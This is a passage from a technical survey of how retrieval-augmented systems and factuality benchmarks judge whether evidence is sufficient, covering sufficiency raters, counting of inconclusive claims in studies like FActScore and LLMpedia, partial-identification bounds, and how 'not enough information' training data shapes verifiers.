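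Suppose a live system handles 1,000 queries and its search fails to find enough text for 50 of them. The rater flags about 46 of those 50, but it also flags 6.5% of the other 950, or about 61. Of its 107 flags, 46 are right, or 43%. If the search fails for 450 of the 1,000 queries instead, 92% of the rater's flags are right.

| Per 1,000 queries | 50 insufficient | 450 insufficient |
|---|---|---|
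| Insufficient and flagged | 46 | 416 |
| Insufficient and missed | 4 | 34 |
| Sufficient but flagged | 61 | 35 |
| Share of flags that are right | 43% | 92% |

Both columns are realistic. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, ran four search methods on the same set of simulated conversations. A language model classified 45.0% of the contexts retrieved by the weakest method as lacking the answer, compared with 4.9% for the strongest. A rater that works well in a prototype can therefore produce mostly false alarms once the search improves.

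Kochergin and Konovalov observed this kind of decline with a cruder flag, which marks a context as insufficient if it contains none of the documents that the benchmark lists as relevant. With the weakest search method, 68% of these flags were right, and with the strongest, only 10%. In a blind audit by a different model, the figures were 70% and 21%. Much of the decline came from a change in how common insufficient contexts were. The flag also became less informative, because a better search often finds the answer in documents missing from the benchmark's list. For example, for a question about why glucose meters respond to glucose but not to other sugars, the search found a passage explaining that the meter's enzyme reacts only with D-glucose, but the benchmark labelled that document irrelevant.

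The estimate of 61 false alarms is rough because it is based on just four errors in the test. The true rate could plausibly be from 2.5% to 15%, which would give 24 to 147 false alarms. The test items were deliberately hard, so ordinary queries might cause fewer.

Long chains of reasoning might cause many more false flags. In *IterCOMP*, Yun and Kim (2026) asked models whether a set of facts was enough to answer a multi-hop question. When every needed fact was there, GPT-4o recognised this in 81.8% of two-step questions but only 67.8% of four-step ones. When a fact was missing, it was right 95.5 to 99.5% of the time. If 950 sufficient queries all needed four steps, a rater with GPT-4o's four-step error rate would wrongly flag about 306 of them, and only about one in seven of its flags would be right.

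The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. If it searches again, it loses a little time and money. If it refuses to answer, it stops 46 unsupported answers but turns away 61 users it could have helped. The absence of a flag is more informative, since only about 4 of the 893 unflagged queries in the first column have insufficient text.

### What the rater found in benchmarks

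Joren and colleagues applied their rater to three common benchmarks for retrieval-augmented systems. It labeled the context insufficient for 22.6% of the questions in FreshQA, where people had picked the web pages by hand. It did so for about 56% of the questions in HotpotQA and 55.4% in MuSiQue, which both consist largely of multi-hop questions.

They then had models answer the questions. When the context was insufficient, they report, leading models were still right 35 to 62% of the time. Their detailed results for these models range from 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on FreshQA to 61% for GPT-4o on MuSiQue. The smaller Gemma 27B was right only 7% of the time on FreshQA and 10% on MuSiQue, but 38% on HotpotQA.

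A model can answer correctly without sufficient text in several ways. It can guess on a yes-or-no question, or when asked which of two bands has more members. It may already know the answer, or know the one fact that the text leaves out. For example, the text may list the actresses in a film but not their television roles, and the model can supply those. It may also guess the intended reading of an ambiguous question. Joren and colleagues think prior knowledge explains most of these correct answers, although many such answers remained after they excluded questions that the models could answer without any text.

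They list mistakes by the rater as another cause, and these may be more common than the 93% suggests. The MuSiQue questions came from the part of the dataset designed to be answerable from the supplied passages, yet the rater judged the passages insufficient for more than half of them. Some of those questions may be faulty. But Yun and Kim's results, also on MuSiQue, show a model wrongly judging passages insufficient on long chains. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) describes a judge that leaned the same way. It disagreed with people 16 times about whether passages answered one step of a MuSiQue question, and in 12 of those cases the people thought the step was answerable and the judge did not.

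The 115 hand-labelled items give similar evidence. Five models correctly answered between 8 and 23% of the items whose text people had judged insufficient, far below the earlier 35 to 62%. The comparison is imperfect because the questions differ, and Joren and colleagues chose the hand-labelled ones to depend on the context. Still, it seems likely that some of the questions counted in the 35 to 62% had sufficient text after all.

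Retrieved text also made models less likely to decline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly without any text and 66.1% with insufficient text. Adding text did increase correct answers overall, but a passage on the right topic seems to encourage models to answer even when it doesn't contain the answer.

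Models can also answer incorrectly when the retrieved text is sufficient. On the hand-labelled items with sufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 14.3% incorrectly and GPT-4o 12.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 3.2% incorrectly but declined to answer another 11.1%.

### Combining the verdict with confidence

The simplest way to use the rater is to decline whenever it rates the text insufficient, but this also discards the correct answers that models can still give in those cases. Joren and colleagues instead combined the rater's verdict with the model's own estimate of whether its answer was right. For open models, they sampled 20 answers and asked the model several times whether its answer was correct. For commercial models, where repeated queries are expensive, they asked for the two most likely answers and a probability for each.

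A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combined the verdict and the estimate into a single score. The system answers only if the score exceeds a threshold. A higher threshold lowers *coverage*, the share of queries the system answers, but usually raises accuracy on those queries. The researchers used FLAMe as the rater here because it is cheaper. It rates long texts one chunk at a time and labels the whole text sufficient if any chunk is, so it can miss an answer whose parts lie in different chunks.

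Combining the sufficiency verdict with the model's confidence raised accuracy on the answered questions by up to 2 to 10% over confidence alone, depending on the model and dataset. On HotpotQA, the gain for Gemini 1.5 Pro was just over 5% at about 70% coverage, or three to four more correct answers for every 70 given. Gemma gained more than 10% on the same dataset when it answered only the questions with the highest scores. On MuSiQue, where Gemma was right only 18.4% of the time, the sufficiency verdict had zero weight in the regression.

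Training a model to decline worked worse. The researchers took 2,000 training questions and, for 400 with insufficient context, replaced the answer with "I don't know". After training on them, the small model Mistral 7B declined 2.2% of MuSiQue questions, down from 11.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

### Asking what is missing

A system can correctly judge that the retrieved text is insufficient, but for the wrong reason. Jain and Garimella's December 2025 method, *identify-then-verify*, first identifies what information is missing and then bases the verdict on that.

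The system runs a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, five times on the question and the retrieved text, and each run produces a guess about what information is missing. The guesses differ because the model's output is partly random. Jain and Garimella chose five runs because disagreement between guesses rose sharply from one run to two and levelled off after four. A second program converts each guess into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and selects the guess most similar, on average, to the others. It compares meanings instead of counting votes because the same guess can be worded differently, as in "the year isn't mentioned" and "it lacks a specific date". If the guesses are too dissimilar, the system can default to "insufficient".

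GPT-4o then checks the selected guess against the text. If it finds the supposedly missing information there, the verdict is "sufficient", otherwise "insufficient". In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether Hilton will expand its NoMad hotels abroad as quickly as two of its other brands, and the text covers Hilton's purchase of NoMad. The selected guess correctly identifies several gaps, including the pace at which the other brands had grown. A system that only had to answer or reply "unanswerable" answered yes and named executives who don't appear in the text.

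Jain and Garimella compared their method with the direct rating prompt of Joren and colleagues, run on GPT-4o. For the multi-hop datasets, they created items with insufficient text by removing the passages that supported the answer. They also excluded questions that GPT-4o could answer without any text, because a model can wrongly attribute to the text an answer it learned in training.

| Dataset | Type of question | Direct rating | Identify-then-verify |
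|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Multi-hop | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Multi-hop | 87.8% | 89.3% |
| MuSiQue-Ans | Longer multi-hop | 64.9% | 71.9% |
| MuSiQue-Full | Same, with harder unanswerable questions | 59.5% | 72.1% |
| BBC | Open-ended, news | 63.9% | 78.8% |
| Reddit | Open-ended, forum posts | 59.5% | 69.7% |
| Yelp | Open-ended, reviews | 61.8% | 68.5% |
| QA2 | Questions with doubtful assumptions | 67.9% | 78.5% |
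| BanditQA | Reading comprehension | 80.7% | 83.3% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading comprehension | 82.9% | 69.5% |
| FaithEval | Text with the answer removed | 78.1% | 57.6% |

The method did best on nine of the eleven datasets. It gained only one or two points on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which mostly require checking for specific facts, but 7 to 15 points on the longer chains and open-ended questions. The three open-ended sets are small, with 158 to 301 questions each. Direct rating did so badly on MuSiQue that it is hard to trust the claim that more than half of that dataset has insufficient context.

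Jain and Garimella attribute the two large losses to the verifier accepting reasonable inferences where the benchmarks required literal statements. One FaithEval question is who owns the rail lines in Victoria, Australia. The text lists the companies that run the trains, and the verifier inferred ownership from this. When they told the verifier to reject inferences, accuracy rose to 84.1% on SQuAD 2.0 and 90.2% on FaithEval, higher than direct rating on both.

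That repair is less impressive than it looks, because they made the verifier stricter after seeing which benchmarks it had failed. Developers of a deployed system don't know in advance how literal each user wants it to be. Every FaithEval item in this test had the answer removed, so a program that always replied "insufficient" would have scored 100%. The test also didn't include a stricter version of the direct rating prompt.

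Another weakness is that the verifier checks only the selected guess. Suppose a text names the director of *Parasite* but gives no birth date. If most of the guesses are that the director's name is missing, the verifier will find the name and label the text sufficient. The method also needs six language model calls per question, although five go to a small model.

Listing what is missing is most useful when the system can search again. *S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to judge the text after each search and list what it still lacks. If the question is which country the director of *Home Alone* was born in, the first search may find only that Chris Columbus directed it. The model then lists his country of birth as missing, and the system includes it in the next query. On HotpotQA, the full system gave the exact answer 43.3% of the time, compared with 27.5% without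 the judge.

This judge was also cautious. It wrongly labeled the text sufficient in 6.4% of cases, and in 31.6% it requested more text although the search had already found all the right articles. Some of those requests may have been justified, because another step had cut the articles down to selected sentences and could have dropped one needed for the answer.

*Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a similar check that Google has built into a commercial product. In the example, a doctor asks for a patient's discharge medications, dietary restrictions and any allergic reactions during a hospital stay. The first search finds the medications and dietary restrictions. A "Sufficient Context Agent" detects that the results don't cover allergies and requests a search for terms such as "rashes", which finds the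 missing information. Unlike the original rater, this agent also reads a draft of the answer. The system answered 90.1% of a set of multi-step questions correctly, and Google reports accuracy up to 34% higher than with a standard single search. The comparison doesn't isolate the agent's contribution, because the product also plans its searches and rewrites the queries.

Searching again works in this example because some file does mention the allergic reaction. Rashtchian and Juan don't describe what the system would tell the doctor if no file mentioned one. The records alone couldn't show whether the patient had no reaction or had one that nobody wrote down.

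## How are uncheckable claims labelled, and how should they be counted?

A sufficiency check gives one verdict for a whole query. But an answer of several paragraphs may contain thirty claims, and the evidence may support twenty of them, contradict two and leave eight open. A single accuracy figure for the answer depends on how those eight are counted. For one large set of model-written articles, the way open claims are counted changes the score by thirty points.

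### Splitting an answer into claims

In a "decompose and verify" pipeline, splitting an answer into claims carelessly can change the verdict. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a podcast about electric vehicles on which the host's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. If a program shortens this to "John Smith supports government regulations", the verifier may find that he opposes regulating health care and mark the claim false, although nothing contradicts the original sentence.

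The tool Claimify works through an answer sentence by sentence. A language model first removes unverifiable content, then checks for ambiguity, and then splits the sentence into claims. Suppose a sentence credits AI with advances in renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B. This could mean that both companies made advances in both fields, or that each made advances in one. If the surrounding text mentions that A builds solar panels and B saves water on farms, Claimify adopts the second reading. If the text doesn't resolve the ambiguity, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts.

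### Two labels or three

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) popularised the pipeline with only two labels. They had three models write biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims each, depending on the model. Annotators set aside irrelevant claims and marked the rest as supported or not supported by English Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of supported claims, and a model's score is the average over the biographies it agreed to write. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, scored 71.5%.

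Annotators marked over a quarter of PerplexityAI's claims "not supported", but not all of these were false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of them. In 13 cases a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. PerplexityAI said, for instance, that the baseball player Eric Hacker had been his league's pitcher of the year, when he had been pitcher of the week. The researchers classed seven more as "page-level contradictions", often because Wikipedia didn't mention something that it should have if it were true. One such claim was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities, which his page doesn't mention. But an actor can easily give to charity without an encyclopedia recording it, so this is a gap in the evidence and hardly a contradiction. Five claims were subjective, three were annotators' mistakes, one was irrelevant, and one was about something on which Wikipedia was itself inconsistent.

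*VERISCORE* defines three verdicts, although its published scores use two. A claim is supported if the search results support every part of it, and contradicted if they contradict any part. It is inconclusive if some part has no evidence either way, or has evidence on both sides. Three annotators applied these definitions to 320 claims and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. The team then merged the last two groups into "unsupported" because contradictions were so rare. In that sample, 94% of the "unsupported" claims were inconclusive.

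Verifiers also do worse with three labels than with two. *VERISCORE* reports that models performed worse when the prompt offered three. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty with a newer pipeline. On 2,468 sentences, the pipeline's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on each label) was 0.74 with two labels and 0.57 with three, compared with 0.50 and 0.33 for guessing. The paper's main results merge "refuted" with "not enough information" as well.

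In VERIFY, the pipeline behind *FactBench*, a model searches in up to five rounds and labels a claim "undecidable" if it finds no evidence that lets it judge the claim confidently. Another tool, Factcheck-GPT, uses the verifying model's memory when the search fails. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that people agreed with 84.6% of Factcheck-GPT's "factual" verdicts, compared with 75.1% of VERIFY's. The model's memory is evidently fairly accurate for many facts, but a verdict based on memory is not checked against reference material, and is likely to be least reliable for new or obscure facts.

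The third label covers different things in different systems. *OpenFC* (2026) has a separate label for credible sources that disagree, but its "not enough information" label includes claims too vague to check. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), "uncertain" means that relevant evidence exists but doesn't resolve the claim, so the label excludes claims with no relevant evidence. One system might therefore label 30% of claims insufficient and another 20%, even with the same claims and evidence.

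### Opinions are not gaps in the evidence

"Betacyanin is like a superhero cape" is a simile, so no evidence could show it to be true or false. "Japanese people encountered tigers in the form of stuffed animals before the Meiji era" is either true or false, but the search results that *VERISCORE* retrieved for it never mention stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together. A pipeline that gives both statements the same label makes the available evidence seem more limited than it is.

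Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, separated claims that lacked enough information from "unevaluable" ones, meaning opinions and other statements that are neither true nor false. They took 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance is free, and collected two answers to each from a pool of eleven models. Three professional annotators checked the 1,913 claims in these answers against up to ten web pages per claim, all from approved sites such as ministries, newspapers and listed companies. They judged 48.6% of the claims supported, 13.1% refuted, 29.2% lacking enough information and 9.1% unevaluable.

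The unevaluable claims remained after an extraction step designed to remove them. Their count is probably too low, since a claim received that label only if all three annotators chose it. Only two of the 1,913 claims without enough information had no pages from the search, and the average was 9.4, so the annotators nearly always had pages to read that did not settle the claim. Some of the missing evidence may exist in PDF files, which Niwa and colleagues excluded because reading long documents would have cost too much.

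An accuracy score can reasonably leave out opinions, since they are neither accurate nor inaccurate, but leaving out a factual claim may hide an error. The line between the two is not sharp. Metropolitansky and Larson had three people mark which sentences contained a factual claim. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement among the three was only 0.44 in the first practice round. It rose to 0.72 in the final round, after they had discussed their disagreements.

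### LLMpedia: a million articles and a large third category

For *LLMpedia*, Muhammed Saeed and Simon Razniewski had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini write an encyclopedia from memory. It started with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush and followed links from each article to new subjects, writing about a million articles in all. A smaller model, gpt-4.1-nano, then extracted up to ten claims from each of 1,000 randomly chosen articles and labelled each claim supported, refuted or insufficient.

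The evidence came in two tiers. The first was the Wikipedia article on the same subject. The second was a web search, which could also cover subjects that Wikipedia lacks. It used up to three pages per subject, blocked Wikipedia and social media, and favoured 133 sites that the researchers had scored for quality, including Britannica, government agencies, scientific journals and news agencies. Unlisted sites ending in .edu, .gov or .org also passed the quality threshold by default, so the second tier was less selective than it appears from the list.

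Both tiers searched only for the subject's name, to keep the article's wording from influencing the evidence. This makes some claims look less checkable than they are. One of the annotators' mistakes in *FActScore* concerned the writer Zamfir Arbore, who was on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia mentions this in its article on the newspaper but not in its article on him, so a judge that reads only the article on him has to label the claim insufficient.

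The judge's instructions strictly prohibit marking a claim "refuted" just because the evidence doesn't address it. For the claim that a school opened in 1920, the verdict is "refuted" if the evidence gives 1850 as the opening year, but "insufficient" if the evidence only places the school in Paris and mentions its art courses. A program then searched the judge's explanations for refuted verdicts for phrases such as "does not mention". It changed the verdict to "insufficient" wherever it found one, which affected 2.3% of the refuted verdicts.

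This rule would have prevented the claim about Kang Ji-hwan's donations from being labelled a contradiction. It works less well when a source is complete. If a page lists every medal an athlete won at the Olympics and the claimed one is missing, the omission is good evidence that the claim is false, yet the rule still requires the label "insufficient".

Wikipedia had an article on 567 of the 1,000 subjects. For these, the judge labelled 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% insufficient. Of the other 433 subjects, 311 had usable pages in the second tier, and the judge labelled 57.6% of claims about them supported, 0.6% refuted and 41.8% insufficient. The researchers left out the remaining 122 subjects, for which the search had found nothing usable. If every claim about those 122 is counted as insufficient, only about 41% of claims about subjects without a Wikipedia article are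 supported.

### How good was the judge?

One person reviewed 99 of the judge's verdicts from the first tier, 33 of each kind, and agreed with 29 of the supported verdicts, 27 of the refuted and 31 of the insufficient. A smaller sample from the second tier gave similar results, except that agreement on refuted claims was only 70%. The reviewer saw the judge's verdict before giving an opinion, which tends to raise agreement. The reviewer also saw the same evidence as the judge, so the review tested how well the judge reads evidence, not whether the claims are true. Some of the published counts must be wrong, because the total number of claims the reviewer found refuted is given as 24, fewer than the 27 refuted verdicts the reviewer agreed with.

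Saeed and Razniewski argue that the judge's errors largely cancel out, because the reviewer found 37 supported claims and the judge found 33. That holds for a sample with equal numbers of each verdict, but in the full results supported verdicts are 57 times as common as refuted ones. If 4 in 33 supported verdicts are wrong there too, about 8 of the 68.4 points should not have been counted, and correcting mistakes among the other verdicts could add back only about 2. This is a rough estimate from four disagreements. Correcting a score for an imperfect judge is also a separate problem from deciding how to count uncheckable claims, which would remain even if every verdict were right.

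### One set of verdicts, several scores

Of 1,000 claims in the proportions found for subjects on Wikipedia, 684 would be supported, 12 refuted and 304 insufficient. Counting the insufficient claims as failures gives a score of 68.4% (684 out of 1,000), while excluding them gives 98.3% (684 out of 696).

*LLMpedia* itself gives 97.1% for the second figure because it averages the scores of individual articles. Suppose one article has ten supported claims, and another has one supported, one refuted and eight insufficient. Without the insufficient claims, their scores are 100% and 50%, which average to 75%. Pooling the claims gives 11 supported out of 12, or 92%.

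Saeed and Razniewski put gpt-5-mini's accuracy more than 21 points below its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. If the insufficient claims were excluded, its accuracy on the same articles would be roughly eight points above its MMLU score. Neither comparison is very informative, because every MMLU question has an answer key.

The same arithmetic works for the other sets of claims. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest possible share of true claims if all the verdicts are right. The table leaves out the unevaluable claims from the Japanese study.

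| Claims | Supported (insufficient counted as failures) | Refuted | Insufficient | Score if insufficient claims are dropped | Possible true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini, subjects on Wikipedia | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% | 98.3% | 68.4–98.8% |
| gpt-5-mini, other subjects with usable pages | 57.6% | 0.6% | 41.8% | 99.0% | 57.6–99.4% |
| 320 claims labelled for *VERISCORE* | 55.0% | 2.8% | 42.2% | 95.1% | 55.0–97.2% |
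| Answers about Japanese misinformation | 53.5% | 14.4% | 32.2% | 78.8% | 53.5–85.6% |

On the "dropped" count, gpt-5-mini does slightly better on subjects that Wikipedia doesn't cover than on those it does, although the model is unlikely to know more about the obscure ones.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues selected prompts for *FactBench* using a "hallucination score". It adds the number of unsupported claims to half the number of undecidable ones, then divides the sum by the square root of the number of checkable claims, so that length doesn't hide a long answer's errors. An answer with 16 checkable claims, of which 2 are unsupported and 4 undecidable, scores (2 + 2) / 4 = 1. To compare models, however, they used the share of claims that were supported, which counts undecidable claims as failures.

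Whether undecidable claims count as failures can decide which model ranks higher. On the hardest prompts, Llama 3.1 405B scored 68.6% and the much smaller Llama 3.1 70B scored 70.1%. The larger model had a lower share of unsupported claims but a higher share of undecidable ones, mainly because it used more subjective adjectives such as "solid" and "well-known". Suppose model A has 70 supported, 15 unsupported and 15 undecidable claims, and model B has 68, 10 and 22. A leads by 70% to 68% if undecidable claims count as failures, but B leads by 87% to 82% if they are excluded. Excluding them is fairer if most of B's extra undecidable claims are opinions, but may overstate B's accuracy if they are obscure facts.

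### The worst case and the best case

The range in the table's last column follows from a short calculation. Let *s*, *r* and *u* be the shares of supported, refuted and insufficient claims, and let *q* be the unknown share of the insufficient claims that are true. If the verdicts are right, every supported claim is true and every refuted one is false, so

true share = *s* + *q* · *u*

The true share is lowest, at *s*, if none of the insufficient claims are true (*q* = 0), and highest, at *s* + *u* = 1 − *r*, if all of them are (*q* = 1). For gpt-5-mini on Wikipedia's subjects, these bounds are 68.4% and 98.8%.

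The economist Charles Manski developed this kind of reasoning, called *partial identification*, from around 1990 for problems such as surveys in which some people don't answer. The true share is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine it, but the data do confine it to a range of width *u*, about 30 points here. Checking a million more claims in the same way would locate the ends of the range more precisely but would not bring them closer together.

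Each way of counting is a guess about *q*, the share of insufficient claims that are true. Counting these claims as failures assumes that all of them are false. Half credit assumes that half are true, which would put gpt-5-mini at about 84%. Dropping them assumes that they are true as often as the settled claims, or 98.3% of the time. Training can involve the same guess. *Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) teaches a model to attach a confidence to each claim it writes, and the first training stage aims for about 0.5 when the evidence is inconclusive. The model learns to be too hesitant about such claims if most of them are true, and too confident if most are false.

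Errors in the verdicts widen the uncertainty further. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), two verifiers checked the same 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool against the comments it had retrieved. One marked 28.8% as unsupported and the other 11.0%. Both gave that verdict on only 8.7% of the claims, and at least one did on 31.1%. The study concludes that the true rate cannot be determined from these measurements.

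### Why dropping claims usually flatters the model

Dropping insufficient claims does no harm if the evidence is equally likely to settle true and false claims, because the settled claims are then representative of the rest. That assumption is seldom plausible when the evidence comes from an encyclopedia or the web.

For some claims, support is much easier to find than refutation. Suppose an answer from gpt-5-mini includes a made-up prize for a little-known chemist. No source will state that she didn't win it, so the rule about silence labels the claim "insufficient". If she had won a real prize, some page might well mention it. False birth years are easier to refute, because a person has only one birth year and any page that gives it refutes all the others. The bias therefore depends on what sort of claims a model makes.

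Leaving out the insufficient claims can make accuracy look much higher than it is. Of the 1,000 claims above, the judge settled 684 as true and 12 as false, which gives a score of 98.3% without the insufficient claims. If false claims are only a fifth as likely to be settled as true ones, there would be about 919 true claims and 81 false ones in total, and the judge would have settled 74% of the true claims and 15% of the false. The real accuracy would then be 92%. If false claims are a tenth as likely to be settled, the real accuracy would be 85%.

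The problem is worse for obscure subjects. In *LLMpedia*, 14.4% of claims were insufficient in articles two links away from Vannevar Bush and 43.0% in those six links away, while the refuted share stayed at about 1%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not state more falsehoods about remoter subjects, and that the available evidence doesn't cover what it knows. The figures would fit equally well if the model invented more claims that no source contradicts. Kalai and colleagues' bound gives some reason to expect more inventions, since it implies that models err more on facts that rarely appear in their training text. In *FActScore*, ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became rarer, but the "not supported" label mixes errors with missing evidence, so the drop doesn't show which explanation is right.

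How these claims are counted also affects comparisons between models. Saeed and Razniewski also had Llama 3.3 70B write an encyclopedia, and checked 1,000 articles from each model without limiting them to subjects both models covered. gpt-5-mini led Llama by 78.6% to 64.5% when claims labelled insufficient counted as failures, and by 97.8% to 94.1% when they were dropped. Either many more of Llama's claims are true but missing from Wikipedia, or more of them are made up, and neither score shows which.

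Counting insufficient claims as failures has the opposite fault, because it penalises a model for correct claims about poorly documented subjects. Training on such a score rewards the model for sticking to claims that are easy to confirm. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found a similar effect when they reproduced five training methods meant to make models more accurate. One method rewards every claim that the evidence supports, relevant to the question or not, and 36% of the biographies from the model trained this way contained irrelevant claims. When the researchers filtered out irrelevant claims, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 15 points for all the methods that give long answers. They also found that the choice of evidence source and the choice of judge each changed the scores more than any of the training methods did.

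### Checking a sample of the insufficient claims

Experts can replace a guess about *q* with an estimate by checking a random sample of the claims labelled insufficient. They need better sources than the judge had, such as archives, specialist databases or people who were there, because otherwise they will mostly repeat its verdict.

Suppose they check 100 of gpt-5-mini's insufficient claims and find that 70 are true. The estimate of *q* is then 0.70, and the estimated true share of all claims is

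68.4% + 0.70 × 30.5% ≈ 90%

The standard error of a 70% share in a sample of 100 is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 points. But *q* applies to only 30.5% of the claims, so the standard error of the overall figure is 0.305 × 4.6, or about 1.4 points. Two standard errors are about 3 points, so the true share probably lies between 87% and 93%, a range of 6 points compared with 30 before the hundred checks.

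This is a good use of the experts' time. If they had checked 100 claims drawn from the whole set and found 90 true, the margin would have been about 6 points either way. The smaller margin depends on trusting the judge's verdicts on the other claims, so it would be wise to have the experts check some of those too.

The sample has to be random. If the experts can skip claims that look tedious, they will tend to pick the better-documented ones, which brings back the bias from dropping hard items. The cost is modest compared with most research budgets. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three annotators and web searches. At that rate, 100 claims would cost $750, though specialists using archives would charge more.

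Experts will also be unable to settle some claims. Suppose that of the 100, they find 55 true and 15 false, and cannot settle 30. In the worst case, all 30 are false, so *q* is 0.55 and the true share of all claims is about 85%. In the best case, all 30 are true, so *q* is 0.85 and the true share is about 94%. Sampling error widens this range by two or three points at each end.

A larger sample would shrink the sampling error but not the nine-point gap between the two cases. Dropping the 30 claims would give a single estimate of 92%, but this again assumes that they are true as often as the claims the experts could settle. Narrowing the gap without that assumption requires new reference material. For the stuffed tigers, that might be a merchant's inventory from the Edo period, if one survives.

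## How often do detectors mistake related text for sufficient evidence?

A count of insufficient claims is accurate only if the verifier can recognise them. This is easy when a search returns nothing, but much harder when it returns a page on the right subject that doesn't settle the claim, because the verifier can mistake shared names and words for support. In a test published in May 2026, a verifier that scored perfectly on claims with no evidence was given 54 claims with related but insufficient evidence. It marked 87% of them as supported and the rest as refuted.

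### Manufacturing missing evidence

Fact-checking datasets pair each supported or refuted claim with the sentences that justify the label. A "not enough information" (NEI) claim has no such sentences, and FEVER, for example, lists no evidence for its NEI claims. The people who build a dataset, or train a verifier on it, therefore have to pair these claims with some other text.

*HOVER* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) contains claims that need facts from up to four Wikipedia articles. One of them, slightly shortened, is that the 1997 Rookie of the Year in the CART racing series drove a Ford Fusion in NASCAR's Sprint Cup. An article on the 1997 season names Patrick Carpentier as the rookie, and his own article mentions the Fusion and the Sprint Cup. The table shows five ways to turn this claim into an NEI example.

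| Method | Text beside the claim | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Empty marker | "No evidence found" | The verifier learns to spot the marker |
| Unrelated passage | A passage about muscle cells | It learns to spot a change of topic |
| Near miss | Trevor Bayne competed in the NASCAR Cup Series in a Ford Fusion | Shared words pass for support |
| Non-supporting sentence from a cited source | The 1997 CART season consisted of 17 races | A relevant source passes for a sufficient one |
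| Missing step | Patrick Carpentier drove a Ford Fusion in the Sprint Cup | Half a proof passes for a whole one |

Related text labelled as insufficient sometimes settles the claim. *Check-COVID* (Wang, Harwood and colleagues, 2023) checked news claims about COVID-19 against the abstracts of scientific papers that the news articles cited. Annotators marked a minimal set of sentences that settled each claim, and the researchers made NEI examples by pairing claims with other sentences from the same abstract. But a minimal set leaves out sentences that repeat the evidence, so some of the "insufficient" sentences may well support the claim. Qiu and colleagues had two people check 250 near misses and non-supporting sentences from another scientific dataset. The text settled the claim in 10.8% of cases, and supported it in about half of those.

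People also disagree about where "refuted" ends and "not enough information" begins. Suppose the claim is that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director, and the text mentions a 2010 film he made with the English director Christopher Nolan. One annotator could label the claim "refuted", while another could choose "not enough information" because Bale might have made another film that year. When a second annotator relabelled 100 claims for *HOVER*, only 63% of the labels matched. Jiang and colleagues therefore merged the two labels into "not supported", which raised agreement to 90%, so researchers can't use the dataset's labels to test whether a verifier recognises missing evidence.

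### What a verifier learns from empty markers

The May 2026 test comes from NEI-CAP, a protocol by Qiu and colleagues that records which method produced each NEI example. They made five versions of SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims and research abstracts. Four versions each used a different method from the table (all but the missing step), and the fifth used non-supporting sentences from predictable positions in a document. The supported and refuted claims stayed comparable across versions, and only the text paired with the NEI claims changed.

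They then trained DeBERTa, a small model that sorts text into categories, on each version separately and tested it on all five. Each test set had 76 supported, 40 refuted and 61 NEI claims. A further test used 54 near misses and non-supporting sentences that people had confirmed to be insufficient and hard. The first four columns below give the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1, for the NEI label.

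| Trained on | Empty markers | Unrelated passages | Near misses | Cited papers | Recall on the 54 hard cases | Hard cases marked "supported" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty markers | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 87.0% |
| Unrelated passages | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 | 0.216 | 57.4% |
| Near misses | 0.725 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 | 0.691 | 14.2% |
| Cited papers | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 | 0.679 | 7.4% |

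The verifier trained on empty markers didn't label any of the hard cases as NEI, and it missed even unrelated passages. On the hard cases, it gave the NEI label an average probability of only 1.3%. Two other small models each failed in the same way in all five training runs.

A verifier trained on empty markers also failed on claims from *HOVER* with one needed fact removed. For example, it gave "supported" a probability of 98% for the claim that Brett Herron's team competes in two particular rugby competitions, even though part of the evidence was missing.

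Training on near misses helped a lot, but the recall of 0.691 somewhat overstates the verifier's ability. The hard cases were near misses and sentences from cited papers, so the same methods produced the training and test examples. A verifier can also get high recall by overusing the insufficient-information label. The published scores imply that the verifier trained on cited papers had an average F1 of only about 0.29 on supported and refuted claims in its own version of the test, compared with about 0.46 for the one trained on near misses.

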